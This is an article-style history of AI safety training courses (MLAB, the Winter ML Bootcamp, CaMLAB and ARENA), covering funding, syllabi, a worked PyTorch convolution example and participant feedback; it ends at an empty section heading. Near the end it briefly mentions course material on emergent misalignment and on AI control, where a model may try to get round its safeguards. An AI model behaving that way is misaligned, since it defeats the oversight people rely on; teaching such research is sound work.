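# The Winter ML Bootcamp (WMLB) and the Origins of ARENA

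## What the Winter ML Bootcamp was and how ARENA began

The Winter ML Bootcamp (WMLB) was a short machine learning course for people who wanted to work on AI safety. The name almost certainly refers to a course that the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a Massachusetts organisation that supports students entering the field, ran in January 2023 in Berkeley, California, and in the Boston area. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a longer course with the same purpose. Callum McDougall founded it in 2022, and it has been based in London since its second run, in 2023. Both courses drew on the curriculum of the earlier Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), so they are often mentioned together. But WMLB did not turn into ARENA, whose first participants had started about three months before WMLB opened.

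Alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, especially as the systems grow more capable. People in the field distinguish it from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Both need many of the same practical skills, such as writing and debugging the code that trains a neural network. The organisers mainly had in mind jobs as research engineers, who build and run the software for machine-learning experiments. Whether such a course is worth its cost depends on its counterfactual value, meaning what it added beyond what the participants would have achieved without it, since a good programmer might have learned the same things alone a few months later.

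### MLAB and the shortage of engineers

Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure organised the first MLAB, from 3 to 22 January 2022. Redwood is a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and Lightcone builds offices and websites for the AI safety community. They held the course at Constellation, a Berkeley office shared by staff of several AI safety organisations, and paid everyone's expenses. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. The organisers planned to invite about 20 people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, 28 people took part.

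The second run, from 15 August to 2 September 2022, had room for about 40 people. The first had drawn many more applicants than it had places. Redwood expected half the participants to be students and half professionals, and warned them not to juggle other commitments because pair programming alone would take about eight hours a day. Readers of the new notice asked for the material to study on their own, and one was considering running an unofficial version in Finland, but Redwood at that point had not made the curriculum public. It later said it had no plans for a third MLAB and offered access to the curriculum on request, so anyone who wanted to teach the course elsewhere could ask for the materials and had no reason to expect competition from Redwood.

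McDougall had started to look into training before MLAB's second run. On 24 April 2022, in *Skilling-up in ML Engineering for Alignment*, McDougall (2022) asked for responses to a survey on behalf of Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, a community interest company in England. He saw two ways to get more engineers into alignment. The first was to recruit experienced engineers, which he left for another post. The second was to help undergraduates and other newcomers gain the experience, and he wanted to know what, if anything, an organiser could do to speed them up. He invited answers from aspiring and working engineers, people who had taken or taught coding courses, and employers who could say what they looked for in a hire. He also asked who would help to develop "any programmes that were founded as a result of this work". He was therefore at least open to a new course by that spring, although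 he did not yet mention ARENA or describe a format.

Callum McDougall seems to have attended MLAB himself in the summer of 2022. In the discussion under ARENA's report on its second run, the person replying on the course's behalf recalled attending the second MLAB, then quitting a job to work on alignment full time. A former participant in the same thread calls the person defending the course Callum. If this was McDougall, he finished MLAB in Berkeley at the start of September 2022 and was running his own course by October.

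### The first ARENA

The best-dated record of that first run is *ARENA-work*, a public code repository where one participant, Rushing, collected exercises from the "2022 Virtual ARENA program" and dated the work to October to December 2022. The exercises start in week zero with networks for recognising images and reach reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in week six. On 8 November, Rushing noted that a week-two attempt to rebuild GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, was still not working. If Rushing was keeping to the timetable, the course would have started around the middle or end of October. Rushing also took a break between weeks three and six, so the repository is a better guide to the order of the material than to the course's official length.

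The bootcamp was small. ARENA's respondent in the later discussion counted only five full-time participants. Rushing's label shows that at least some people took part online. In an undated forum comment, probably about this run, McDougall told a prospective applicant that he expected full-time attendance in "the virtual program". He promised to mark the more important sections and to arrange the material so that missing one day would not put anyone behind. It is unclear whether the five full-time participants also worked online or met in person while others followed remotely, and, if they did meet, where.

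### The winter courses of January 2023

While McDougall's first group was still at work, students in Massachusetts were preparing their own bootcamp. Two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, had grown in three months from about 15 people reading papers together to an introductory programme with over 230 applicants and about 130 members. Looking back on the term, their organisers said one of their mistakes was letting this introductory teaching cut into their activities on machine-learning engineering. They planned an "MLAB-inspired" bootcamp with CBAI for January 2023. It was open to current students who cared about AI safety but had little machine-learning experience, and applications closed on 4 December.

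CBAI was a new organisation with four founders, who signed with first names only: Kuhan, Trevor, Xander and Alexandra. Some of them had been running events for the Harvard and MIT groups. On 2 December 2022, two days before the deadline, Kuhan, Trevor and colleagues introduced the organisation and mentioned that a winter bootcamp built on Redwood's MLAB curriculum was already under way as part of its work. They were still hiring for most jobs, from co-director to operations associate.

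Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, funded the bootcamps in Berkeley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It recommended two grants to CBAI, totalling $284,629. The grants also paid for a student research programme at Harvard and MIT, so Open Philanthropy spent at most this amount on the bootcamps.

Another camp took place in Cambridge, England, in the same month, and the two are easy to confuse. Barnard, Hardie and colleagues organised it with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a local group, and it ran from 2 to 10 January 2023. Participants worked in an office on Sidney Street, slept at Emmanuel College, and followed a curriculum based on the first two weeks of MLAB. The organisers offered mentors £200 for a full day. They let some people attend online but set a higher bar for them, because they expected remote progress to be much harder. An organiser posting as hannah (2023) later reported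 125 applicants for 20 places in *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*.

The English organisers accepted applications from anywhere, but they advised people in the United States and Canada to apply as well for the "CBAI Winter ML Bootcamp, happening either in Boston or Berkeley", which had a deadline of 4 December. This version of the full name is the closest match to the abbreviation WMLB. None of the notices gives the name and initials together, so the link between them is inferred from matching documents.

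They match well. The deadline is the one the Harvard and MIT groups gave for their bootcamp with CBAI, and the places are those in Open Philanthropy's grants. The other possible readings of the abbreviation don't fit. When hannah recruited teaching assistants in February 2023, she hoped for people who had completed "MLAB, WMLB or the Cambridge Winter ML Camp", and she is unlikely to have listed the English camp twice under different names. Two months later, ARENA's organisers described their programme as "comparable to MLAB or WMLB" but longer, which would make no sense if WMLB were ARENA's earlier name. The identification would be wrong only if there was a second, unrecorded winter bootcamp that also derived from MLAB and was known to the same people.

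Before the event, the English organisers thought the American course would take place in Boston or Berkeley. By February, hannah was writing about bootcamps that had happened "in Cambridge, Berkeley and Boston", so CBAI probably ran the course in both cities. It probably lasted about two weeks, because Rio P, announcing a later course in Oxford, said the team there had cut MLAB from three weeks to two, much as "WMLB was condensed last year".

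The public record does not include WMLB's exact dates, the names of its teachers or the number of people who attended, nor any sign that McDougall took part. His forum profile presents him as the founder of ARENA and does not mention WMLB. His listed posts include the April 2022 survey and the call for ARENA's second run a year later, with no announcement of a winter bootcamp in between. The lack of any mention is weak evidence against a small role, since a guest teacher might never have written about the course, but much better evidence that he did not found or lead it.

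### CaMLAB and ARENA 2.0

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub scheduled another English bootcamp, the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB), for 26 March to 8 April 2023, with 20 to 25 places, free accommodation and a curriculum that again came from MLAB. Some people also took part in more than one course. Rudolf Laine, a mentor at the January camp, had learned the material at the original MLAB and found that teaching it was a good way to revise.

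To attract applicants, hannah published feedback from the January camp. Of those who answered, 94% rated the camp as more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time, and 71% rated it as much more valuable. These percentages are consistent with 17 respondents. The respondents were at the end of an intense and sociable week and had to guess how valuable the alternative would have been, so the figures are better evidence that they were glad they came than of how much the camp added.

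ARENA's second run, ARENA 2.0, was bigger than any of the winter courses. McDougall posted the call for applicants on 17 April 2023, and the course was due to start on 22 May in the Moorgate WeWork offices in London. It would last six weeks and take between 15 and 25 people. The extra weeks allowed time for deeper study and for a capstone project, an open-ended piece of work done in the last days of a course. Applicants filled in a form, took a coding test and had an interview. The organisers planned to pay each participant a stipend of roughly $3,000 to $4,500, which would have to cover accommodation. They chose the building partly because SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, was using the same offices, and they hoped participants would see at first hand what work on AI safety could look like.

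Funding grew with the programme. Open Philanthropy had given ARENA its first grant, of $18,800, in February 2023. For the larger programme, it recommended $223,569 to Conjecture, an AI company that was to act as host. The companion grant, $146,165 to the charity AI Safety Support, dates from May 2023 according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023). Together the two grants come to almost twenty times the February sum. They were separate from Open Philanthropy's funding for CBAI and went to different recipients in a different country, which is one more reason to treat ARENA and WMLB as two projects with a common funder.

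Under the call for ARENA 2.0, someone who had already done WMLB asked which day it would make sense to join. They remembered WMLB's teaching on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, as not very polished, but did not want to sit through reinforcement learning again. ARENA replied that the first week of WMLB or MLAB "maps quite closely" onto ARENA's own first week, apart from some additions on tools and coding practice. It said a WMLB graduate could start some way into the second week, and would reach the interpretability material on the Wednesday if they skipped the sessions on training language models.

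After WMLB, CBAI and MIT's student group, MAIA, hosted another bootcamp, the Cambridge Bootcamp for Research in Interpretability and Alignment (CAMBRIA), named for Cambridge, Massachusetts. If WMLB has a descendant, it is more likely CAMBRIA than ARENA. ARENA stayed in London and scheduled its ninth run for October and November 2026.

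## The case for learning by building models, and what the courses taught

In MLAB and the courses that borrowed from it, participants spent most of each day coding with a partner, building small working versions of the tools and models that researchers use. The organisers Kathryn O'Rourke and McDougall argued for this method in their report on ARENA 2.0, calling hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck" for people starting a career in AI safety. They thought academic programmes were far behind current practice. Participants told them that undergraduate courses had not covered transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. People could study alone, but they often found it hard or lacked the resources.

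In Redwood Research's notice for the second MLAB, Shlegeris wrote that he wanted people to implement small things in a carefully planned order, rather than read papers or try to reproduce a whole paper at once, because small exercises give much faster feedback. Someone who writes a ten-line function can run it immediately and see whether it works, while someone reproducing a paper may work for a week before getting a bad result and then have to search the whole program for the mistake. Someone who only reads a paper may never find out that they misunderstood it. Shlegeris admitted that some of his views on how to do machine-learning research were slightly unusual, but he did not think he was training people only for Redwood, and he guessed that the best curriculum for engineers elsewhere would not be very different.

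The organisers also thought people learned faster in pairs, with teaching assistants in the room. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a 2025 guide by a graduate of the in-person course, explains why. Participants programmed in pairs for six or seven hours a day. Some people could not work that intensely alone, but partners took turns, so neither had to concentrate the whole time. When one got stuck, the other often knew what to do, and if neither did, they could ask an assistant. The graduate had not tried the course alone, so this explanation is partly a guess.

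Richard Ren, a University of Pennsylvania student who attended the January camp in Cambridge, England, estimated that his time there was "at least 3-5x as productive" as focused study alone. He credited the assistants and his fellow participants. hannah published the estimate to attract applicants to CaMLAB, so it is probably more favourable than most. CaMLAB's assistants were to give short morning lectures, then spend the day answering questions on everything from bugs in people's code to the underlying concepts.

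Some people doubt that this pace is good for understanding. *deco's quick takes* describes working through the ARENA material alone and objects that pair programming encourages people to skim the reading to finish a notebook in a day. deco got more from flashcards, videos and extra reading. Redwood had anticipated the problem and told applicants that it would rather they understood the material deeply than finished it. That is hard to manage in a group, though, because organisers need everyone on roughly the same exercises to pair people up. Going slowly also delays projects. One reader of the 2025 guide calculated that someone who covered one day of ARENA's material a week would need about half a year before starting any.

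*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* objects instead that ARENA's notebooks don't teach the skills of day-to-day research, which it considers the bottleneck. It recommends four one-week research sprints after a week of engineering training. It accepts that people learn by doing and disputes only what they should do. Shlegeris's point about feedback is still a reason against the proposal for beginners, who would have to find their mistakes inside a much larger project.

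MLAB taught little about alignment itself, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris thought that alignment research on machine-learning systems took basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge to alignment later. He made a partial exception for interpretability, which he emphasised throughout because he thought it was a good way to understand models and useful for many kinds of research. Participants could also question visiting alignment researchers.

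This is a good argument for people who have already decided to work on alignment. But if the skills are general, graduates can use them just as easily in capabilities research. Redwood guarded against this mainly through admissions, where it strongly favoured people who wanted to work on alignment or another part of effective altruism. ARENA kept a similar balance between general skills and alignment content. The 2025 graduate found almost nothing in the course about how to align an AI system, and a reader replied that people could learn this elsewhere and come to ARENA for the skills.

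### From a raytracer to reinforcement learning

The clearest record of a two-week version of the syllabus is the schedule hannah published for CaMLAB, with ten days of programming. WMLB's own schedule does not seem to be public. The Oxford course that Rio P announced had nearly the same topics as CaMLAB in the same order, and WMLB probably did too, since it condensed MLAB in much the same way as the Oxford course.

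CaMLAB's participants were to start by building a raytracer in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. A raytracer draws a scene by tracing rays of light from a camera and calculating which surface each one hits. Building one is good practice with tensors, the grids of numbers that PyTorch works on, though it involves no machine learning. A beginner's program handles rays one at a time, but participants learn to process thousands in a single operation, as they will later have to do with images and text.

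The second day covered convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so a kernel that detects an edge in one corner will detect it anywhere else. A convolutional neural network stacks many layers of convolutions. On the third day participants built a ResNet (residual network), an image classifier in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. At MLAB, participants wrote every layer themselves and then loaded the weights of a model someone else had already trained. This was a demanding test of their code, because a mistake in one layer will usually make the network's answers wrong.

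Backpropagation, the next topic, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Suppose a model has one weight *w* and predicts *wx* for an input *x*. If the correct value is *y* and the error is (*wx* − *y*)², the derivative of the error with respect to *w* is 2(*wx* − *y*)*x*. In a real network, PyTorch records each operation and applies the chain rule from calculus, working backwards from the error to every weight. Participants built a small framework that does the same.

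On the fifth day participants studied optimisers, the rules for changing the weights once the derivatives are known. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the derivative from each weight. That multiple is called the learning rate. It is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training starts, and participants also practised searching for good hyperparameters. The 2025 graduate was struck that Adam, a widely used optimiser, takes only a few lines of code, but thought people short of time could treat optimisers and backpropagation as black boxes. So even those who like the method disagree about how much to build from scratch.

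The second week began with a GPT-style transformer, a model that predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. In its attention layers, each position in the text computes a score for every earlier position and takes in more information from those with high scores. Two days of mechanistic interpretability followed. The exercises on this topic in ARENA's code repository for its second run give a good idea of the work. Participants use TransformerLens, a library by the researcher Neel Nanda, to look for induction heads in a small transformer. These are parts of attention layers that help a model continue a repeated phrase. If a surname followed a first name earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict the surname when the first name comes up again.

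CaMLAB ended with two days of reinforcement learning. Its schedule gives no details, but the Oxford plan started with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts has to balance trying new machines against using the best one so far. Participants then wrote a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each possible action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how far they move in one update.

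The full MLAB also covered ways to split a large model across several processors, and had an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The syllabus had changed a good deal from the one outlined in Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, which had a week each on PyTorch, building transformers and training them, with no mention of reinforcement learning or interpretability.

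### Writing a convolution

A one-dimensional convolution is small enough to follow in full. Take the input [1, 2, 3, 4] and the kernel [1, 0, −1]. The kernel has three numbers, so it fits over the input in two places, and the two windows it covers are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. Multiplying each window by the kernel, number by number, and adding up gives

1×1 + 2×0 + 3×(−1) = −2

2×1 + 3×0 + 4×(−1) = −2

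so the output is [−2, −2]. In general, an input of length *n* and a kernel of length *k* give *n* − *k* + 1 outputs.

On CaMLAB's second day, participants approached this with a function called as_strided. A computer keeps the four input numbers in a row in memory. A tensor combines that row with a size and a set of strides, which specify how many places to move along the row when an index goes up by one. According to PyTorch's *torch.as_strided* documentation, the function creates a view of an existing tensor with whatever size and strides the programmer chooses. Here the programmer asks for two rows of three numbers, with both strides equal to 1:

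```
x = torch.tensor([1., 2., 3., 4.])
k = torch.tensor([1., 0., -1.])
windows = x.as_strided(size=(2, 3), stride=(1, 1))
windows @ k    # tensor([-2., -2.])
```

The entry in row *i* and column *j* comes from position *i* + *j* in memory, counting from zero, so the first row is [1, 2, 3] and the second is [2, 3, 4]. The numbers 2 and 3 appear in both rows, but the computer stores only one copy of each. The last line multiplies the table of windows by the kernel.

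PyTorch has a built-in function that returns the same answer in one line, but someone who calls it learns only that convolutions exist and which arguments to supply. Writing the version above also shows that a convolution can be expressed as a matrix multiplication, which helps to explain why it runs fast on hardware built for multiplying matrices. *Convolutional Networks Implementation* (2022) describes the same method for images, where as_strided lays out overlapping blocks without copying the data.

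The exercise also makes some common bugs easier to understand. If a programmer changes the 3 in the first window, the 3 in the second window may change as well, because they are the same number in memory. According to PyTorch's documentation, changing overlapping views in place has undefined results and may not produce an error message. A wrong stride can be just as hard to notice. With the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and a first stride of 2, the same code would produce the windows [1, 2, 3] and [3, 4, 5], which are valid for a convolution that moves two places at a time but may not be what the programmer wanted.

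Participants may also learn that the name "convolution" is slightly wrong. The course notes *unit 4.0* point out that a mathematician's convolution flips the kernel first, which here would give [2, 2]. The unflipped version is strictly a correlation. The difference hardly matters in a neural network, because training sets the weights and can produce either version.

Few engineers would write a convolution like this at work, and PyTorch's documentation recommends using other functions instead of as_strided where possible. But students who write one learn to work out why a library function has returned something unexpected, which researchers studying a model's internals will often need to do.

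### How WMLB compared with ARENA 2.0

The unidentified WMLB graduate who asked where to join ARENA 2.0 also complained that WMLB's interpretability teaching had left out indirect object identification and superposition. McDougall probably wrote the reply, since he had promised in ARENA's notice to answer comments.

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 usually gives the right answer, Mary. Researchers at Redwood traced how a small version of GPT-2 does this. Some attention heads detect that one name occurs twice, others reduce the attention to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name into the answer. Their analysis became a standard teaching example because it shows how several parts of a real language model work together.

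Superposition is a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons. A layer with two neurons could give each of two features its own neuron, or it could represent five features as five directions spread around a circle. The five would interfere somewhat when several are active together, but this causes little trouble if most features are rarely active. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot simply read off its meaning.

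The main papers on both topics came out in the autumn of 2022, after Redwood had finished its last MLAB, so a January course built on MLAB's materials could easily have left them out. But in *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall recalls explaining the first topic, indirect object identification, to participants in "the Boston Winter ML Bootcamp", which he describes as an MLAB spin-off from early 2023. The graduate may have attended in Berkeley, or the explanation may have been an extra outside the written curriculum. McDougall therefore had at least a small role at WMLB, though he does not say that he helped to organise it.

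For ARENA he turned both topics into full exercises. He first reproduced the published results himself, then divided the work into steps that each tested one idea, and wrote hints for the places where he had got stuck. For indirect object identification he needed several versions of path patching, a technique in which a researcher copies an internal value from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another, along a chosen route, to see how the answer changes. He made the simplest version the first exercise.

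The first weeks of the two courses differed less. ARENA's additions to those weeks included PyTorch Lightning (a library that handles much of the routine training code), checking variable types, testing and debugging in a code editor, and using GPT models to help with programming.

The bigger difference was time. ARENA 2.0's plan had five chapters, numbered from 0 to 4, which filled 30 weekdays:

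| Chapter | Planned days | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fundamentals | 5 | PyTorch, convolutional and residual networks, backpropagation, optimisation |
| 1. Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 9 | Building and training GPT-2, then studying what transformers compute |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | 6 | Basic theory and experiments in simulated environments |
| 3. Training at scale | 4 | Graphics processors and ways to divide training among them |
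| 4. Capstone projects | 6 | Open-ended work related to the course |

The organisers planned to spend nine of the 24 days before the capstone on transformers and interpretability, compared with three of ten at CaMLAB. This was only a slightly larger share, but three times as many days. When the course ran, they shortened this chapter to eight days and gave reinforcement learning seven. Only four of the eight days were compulsory. For the other four, participants chose from sets of exercises that included indirect object identification and superposition, so an ARENA graduate might still have skipped a topic that the WMLB graduate had missed.

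The reinforcement learning chapter also went further than the Oxford plan. Participants could apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to transformers like those they had built earlier. This method bases the reward on people's judgements of a model's outputs. In the chapter on scale, they learned three ways to split training across processors. The processors can each hold a full copy of the model and train it on different data, hold different layers, or split the calculations within a single layer.

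O'Rourke and McDougall named the researcher Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and Redwood's MLAB as ARENA's two main sources. They also credited feedback from the first ARENA, which had drawn on both. McDougall said that most of the first chapter was based on the MLAB exercises, and that several sections on transformers were based on Nanda's notebooks. David Quarel worked on many of the reinforcement learning sections.

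## What ARENA changed after its early runs

ARENA 2.0 ended on 30 June 2023. In ARENA's report that September, O'Rourke and McDougall described what had gone badly and what they planned to do about it, relying mostly on an exit survey with 16 responses. The median scores for well-structured material, out of 10, were 9 for the chapter on transformers and interpretability, 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training at scale. For intellectual challenge, the median was 9 for the first chapter and 7 for each of the other two. Participants therefore found the later chapters fairly demanding but not very well organised.

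Participants who had hoped to learn about training at scale or reinforcement learning from human feedback felt they had learned only a little. They had worked with existing libraries that hid the important details, and would rather have built things from first principles. The complaint was awkward because the course was modelled on MLAB, which centred on building things from scratch. O'Rourke and McDougall accepted it, and also blamed testing, which had been less thorough for the last two chapters than for the first two.

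The chapter on training at scale was badly organised. The organisers decided to stop teaching the subject separately and move its most important parts into other chapters. This probably had a drawback, because most participants thought they could not have learned the material without ARENA. They thought the same about transformers and interpretability.

ARENA kept reinforcement learning in the curriculum. In the ARENA 6.0 survey in 2025, 9 of 27 participants named it as their favourite part, more than chose any other. The question and the participants differed from those in 2023, but the result is still good evidence that the chapter had improved.

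### ARENA 3.0 and the move to LISA

O'Rourke and McDougall also thought they had spent too much time on mechanistic interpretability relative to other safety research. They liked teaching it because beginners get quick feedback, need little computing power or prior knowledge, and can find plenty of open problems. But the organisers suspected that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because courses like ARENA had produced so much material on it. They wanted to cover techniques for changing a model's internal values as well as interpreting them, and to introduce other research areas through projects at the end of the course.

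They were slow to add whole new subjects. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted more help from experts first, and worried that good teaching material on any of these subjects might also speed up capabilities research. In November 2023, when ARENA invited applications for its third run, the organisers promised a "much more extensive" chapter on transformers and interpretability, including ways to steer a model by changing its activations. The chapter shrank from eight days to five, but the whole course was shorter too, so the chapter still took up a third of the days before the final projects.

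The third run was to last four weeks instead of six, with an optional first week. Participants would finish by replicating a published paper instead of choosing their own capstone project, although the capstone was back by the fourth run. The organisers added image-generating models to the first week and cut less essential material from it, including array strides, which CaMLAB's participants had used in the convolution exercise.

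O'Rourke and McDougall also promised better reading groups. They admitted that the 2023 groups had lacked a clear plan, and they chose new readings to match each week's coding. While participants implemented reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, they would read about reward misspecification, where the reward given to a model fails to capture what its designers wanted. It is unclear how well this worked, because the organisers wrote much more about guest speakers than about reading groups in their later reports.

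The last big problem was cost. For the third run, ARENA moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by AI safety organisations and independent researchers, where the organisers expected to pay less per desk. They also stopped paying stipends. Participants would instead get meals, £1,000 towards housing and £500 towards travel, plus up to £500 for a visa.

ARENA seems to have become cheaper per person as a result. Open Philanthropy's two grants for the enlarged second run totalled about $370,000, or $15,000 to $23,000 per participant, depending on whether there were 25 people or only the 16 who answered the survey. A reader of the report on the fourth run cited a public Open Philanthropy grant of £245,895 for it, then worth about $320,000, or just under $10,000 for each of the 33 participants. The comparison is rough, since a grant may also fund work on the materials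 or another run. Still, it suggests that the grants are a poor measure of ARENA's growth after 2023, because the number of participants rose while the funding did not. In later reports, the organisers thank Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) but do not give amounts.

| Run | Dates | Weeks | Participants | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | May to June 2023 | 6 | At least 16 | Longer course with a capstone |
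| 3.0 | January to February 2024 | 4 | 11 | Move to LISA, no separate chapter on training at scale |
| 4.0 | September to October 2024 | 5 | 33 | New week on evaluating language models |
| 5.0 | April to May 2025 | 5 | 28 | Careers advice, better housing, longer notice |
| 6.0 | September to October 2025 | 5 | 27 | Agent exercises rebuilt |
| 7.0 | January to February 2026 | 5 | 29 | Everyone housed in one building |
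| 8.0 | May to June 2026 | 5 | 26 | Alignment science and other new material |

The organisers' documented lessons came from ARENA's own participants rather than from WMLB. In the call for the third run, they said they might help university groups teach a version of ARENA's curriculum, and cited as precedents WMLB and CaMLAB, which had taught versions of MLAB's. The same call offered a full-time virtual programme for 20 to 40 people. By 2025 the organisers thought they could do more good by supporting outside learners than by making further small improvements to the London course, and in 2026 they gathered all the exercises on a new learning website.

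### How McDougall writes exercises

McDougall writes other exercises much as he wrote the ones on indirect object identification, by reproducing a result and then splitting the work into steps that each cover one idea. He likes to start from code that already works, such as another researcher's notebook, and when he doesn't understand something, he works it out and writes himself an explanation. For each of the three sets of exercises he has described in detail, he did most of the reproducing in one intense weekend. After reproducing a result, he goes back through the notebook as if he were a student. He tries to end every section with a visible result, such as a graph or some text from a language model, because that is more satisfying than passing a test.

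His exercises on function vectors are an example. A function vector is a list of numbers that researchers extract from a language model while it does a task, such as giving the opposites of words. Adding the vector to the model's internal values while it processes a different prompt tends to make it do the same task. McDougall first planned to have participants run the model once to extract the vector and again to insert it. Then he realised that nnsight, the library he was using, could do both in a single run, and he drew a diagram to clarify the difference for himself. In the finished exercises, participants write the two steps separately and then combine them, with a polished version of his diagram to help.

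He looks for topics that teach both theory and coding, need little computing power, and preferably belong to an active area of research. He left out causal tracing, an influential method for finding which parts of a model matter for a particular answer, partly because few people were still working on it and partly because he didn't think students would find it satisfying to implement.

This method deals with some of the complaints from 2023, since exercise writers who have built everything themselves are less likely to hide the details behind a library. It can't replace testing by students. O'Rourke and McDougall considered in-person courses one of the fastest ways to get feedback on new material, so the first group to use an exercise will also find many of its faults.

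### The evaluations week

In its fourth run, ARENA added a week on evaluating language models. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave, for instance whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The organisers explained that evaluations had become a crucial part of AI safety and that they knew of no good course materials on them. Participants start with threat modelling, which means working out how a model might cause harm and therefore what to test. They use language models to generate multiple-choice questions and run the tests with Inspect, a library from the UK AI Security Institute. They then build agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps.

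Twelve of the 33 participants filled in a feedback form, rating the week 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. Their most common complaint was about bugs in the code. Participants guessed that they could have learned the material alone in 1.6 weeks, compared with 3.7 weeks for interpretability, and the organisers concluded that the week should be more challenging. The organisers planned to spend less time on writing prompts by hand and more on agents and the software for running evaluations.

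ARENA kept trying to improve its week on evaluations. In the fifth run it moved the week after reinforcement learning, and reported no substantial difference in how participants engaged with either subject. For the sixth, it reported rebuilding the exercises on agents to use Inspect. In the eighth run, participants still thought they could have learned the week's content alone in 1.3 weeks, and only one of 26 chose it as their favourite. They often found the exercises less polished than earlier ones, with less immediate feedback on their progress. Some wanted to know how to tell a strong evaluation from a weak one.

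The organisers may never completely solve this, because evaluations don't give the fast feedback that Shlegeris valued in small exercises. An evaluation can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, and no automatic check will detect the mistake. Participants asked for more advice on baselines and statistical significance, and that would probably help more than another round of debugging.

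### Housing, careers and choosing partners

Participants in the fourth run also complained about their accommodation, which had maintenance problems and was far from the office. Several said they had too little notice to take five weeks off work, because ARENA had announced the course only two months before it began. For the fifth run, the organisers raised the housing budget, booked earlier and visited every property. They gave successful applicants six weeks' notice instead of a month. Because of complaints that the course ended abruptly, they also added careers talks and conversations with former participants to the capstone week.

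In the seventh run, ARENA housed everyone in one building near LISA instead of booking separate flats. Participants liked the rooms and the chance to spend time together. The average rating for overall enjoyment rose from 8.9 to 9.7 out of 10, although the curriculum had hardly changed since the sixth run. Better housing may have contributed, but the participants were also different. In the eighth run, the organisers housed participants in a building in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes from the office, with no air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. The average rating fell to 8.8. The organisers now plan to require air conditioning in summer and to give more weight to distance from the office.

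ARENA also changed how it pairs participants for programming. By the sixth run, they were filling in a two-minute form at the end of each day that included questions about how well they had worked with their partner. An algorithm uses the answers to match people with the partners they work best with. In the eighth run, most participants liked pair programming, and many considered it the most valuable format for the material. But they disagreed about it more than about anything else in the course, and better matching does not help those who would rather work alone.

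### ARENA 8.0

The eighth run, from 25 May to 26 June 2026, began with an optional week on the fundamentals of neural networks. Participants then spent one week on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, and one on evaluations, and finished with a week of capstone projects. A hackathon gave them another chance to do a short research project.

The timetable was similar to earlier ones, but the organisers had just completed what ARENA called its biggest ever expansion of the material. McDougall wrote a new chapter on alignment science, the experimental study of how and why models misbehave. One set of exercises covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Another covers investigator agents, AI systems that question and test other models to find unwanted behaviour. According to *New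 ARENA material*, participants also replicate research on "thought anchors", the sentences in a model's written reasoning that most affect its conclusion. Each set of exercises takes a day or two.

The new interpretability exercises covered three techniques. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values, for example to detect whether it is processing a true or false statement. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about these values in ordinary language. Attribution graphs show which internal features contributed to an output and how they affected one another. Participants can build these graphs from scratch before using a ready-made library, an approach people had wanted from the later chapters in 2023.

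David Quarel wrote new material on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. James Hindmarch, who now led the programme, added exercises on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get round its safeguards.

This gave participants a much broader view of safety research than ARENA 2.0 had, but the programme had no extra week to fit it in. ARENA reported that several people found the interpretability week too intense, and some had reached only about halfway through the intended material. Around ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, most often because they felt rushed, especially in reinforcement learning, while a similar number praised the lectures. One participant asked whether ARENA should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, as O'Rourke and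 McDougall had wondered three years earlier.

LISA had become crowded. Four participants said the crowding had made it harder to concentrate, and some mentioned talks held right next to the desks. Others enjoyed the bustle, and 21 of the 26 gave the highest score for the value of being there. Many of them had learned most about the field over lunch and dinner with other people in the building, so a quieter office might have been less useful to them.

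The organisers were considering afternoon drop-in sessions and bookable meetings with teaching assistants for the hardest days. They did not plan to lengthen the course, although six participants had found it too short. In its call for the ninth run, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026, ARENA kept broadly the same structure and offered about 30 places. It also offered to pay for all travel, accommodation and meals, much more than the third run's fixed allowances.

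## Whether graduates go into alignment work, and whether the course is the reason

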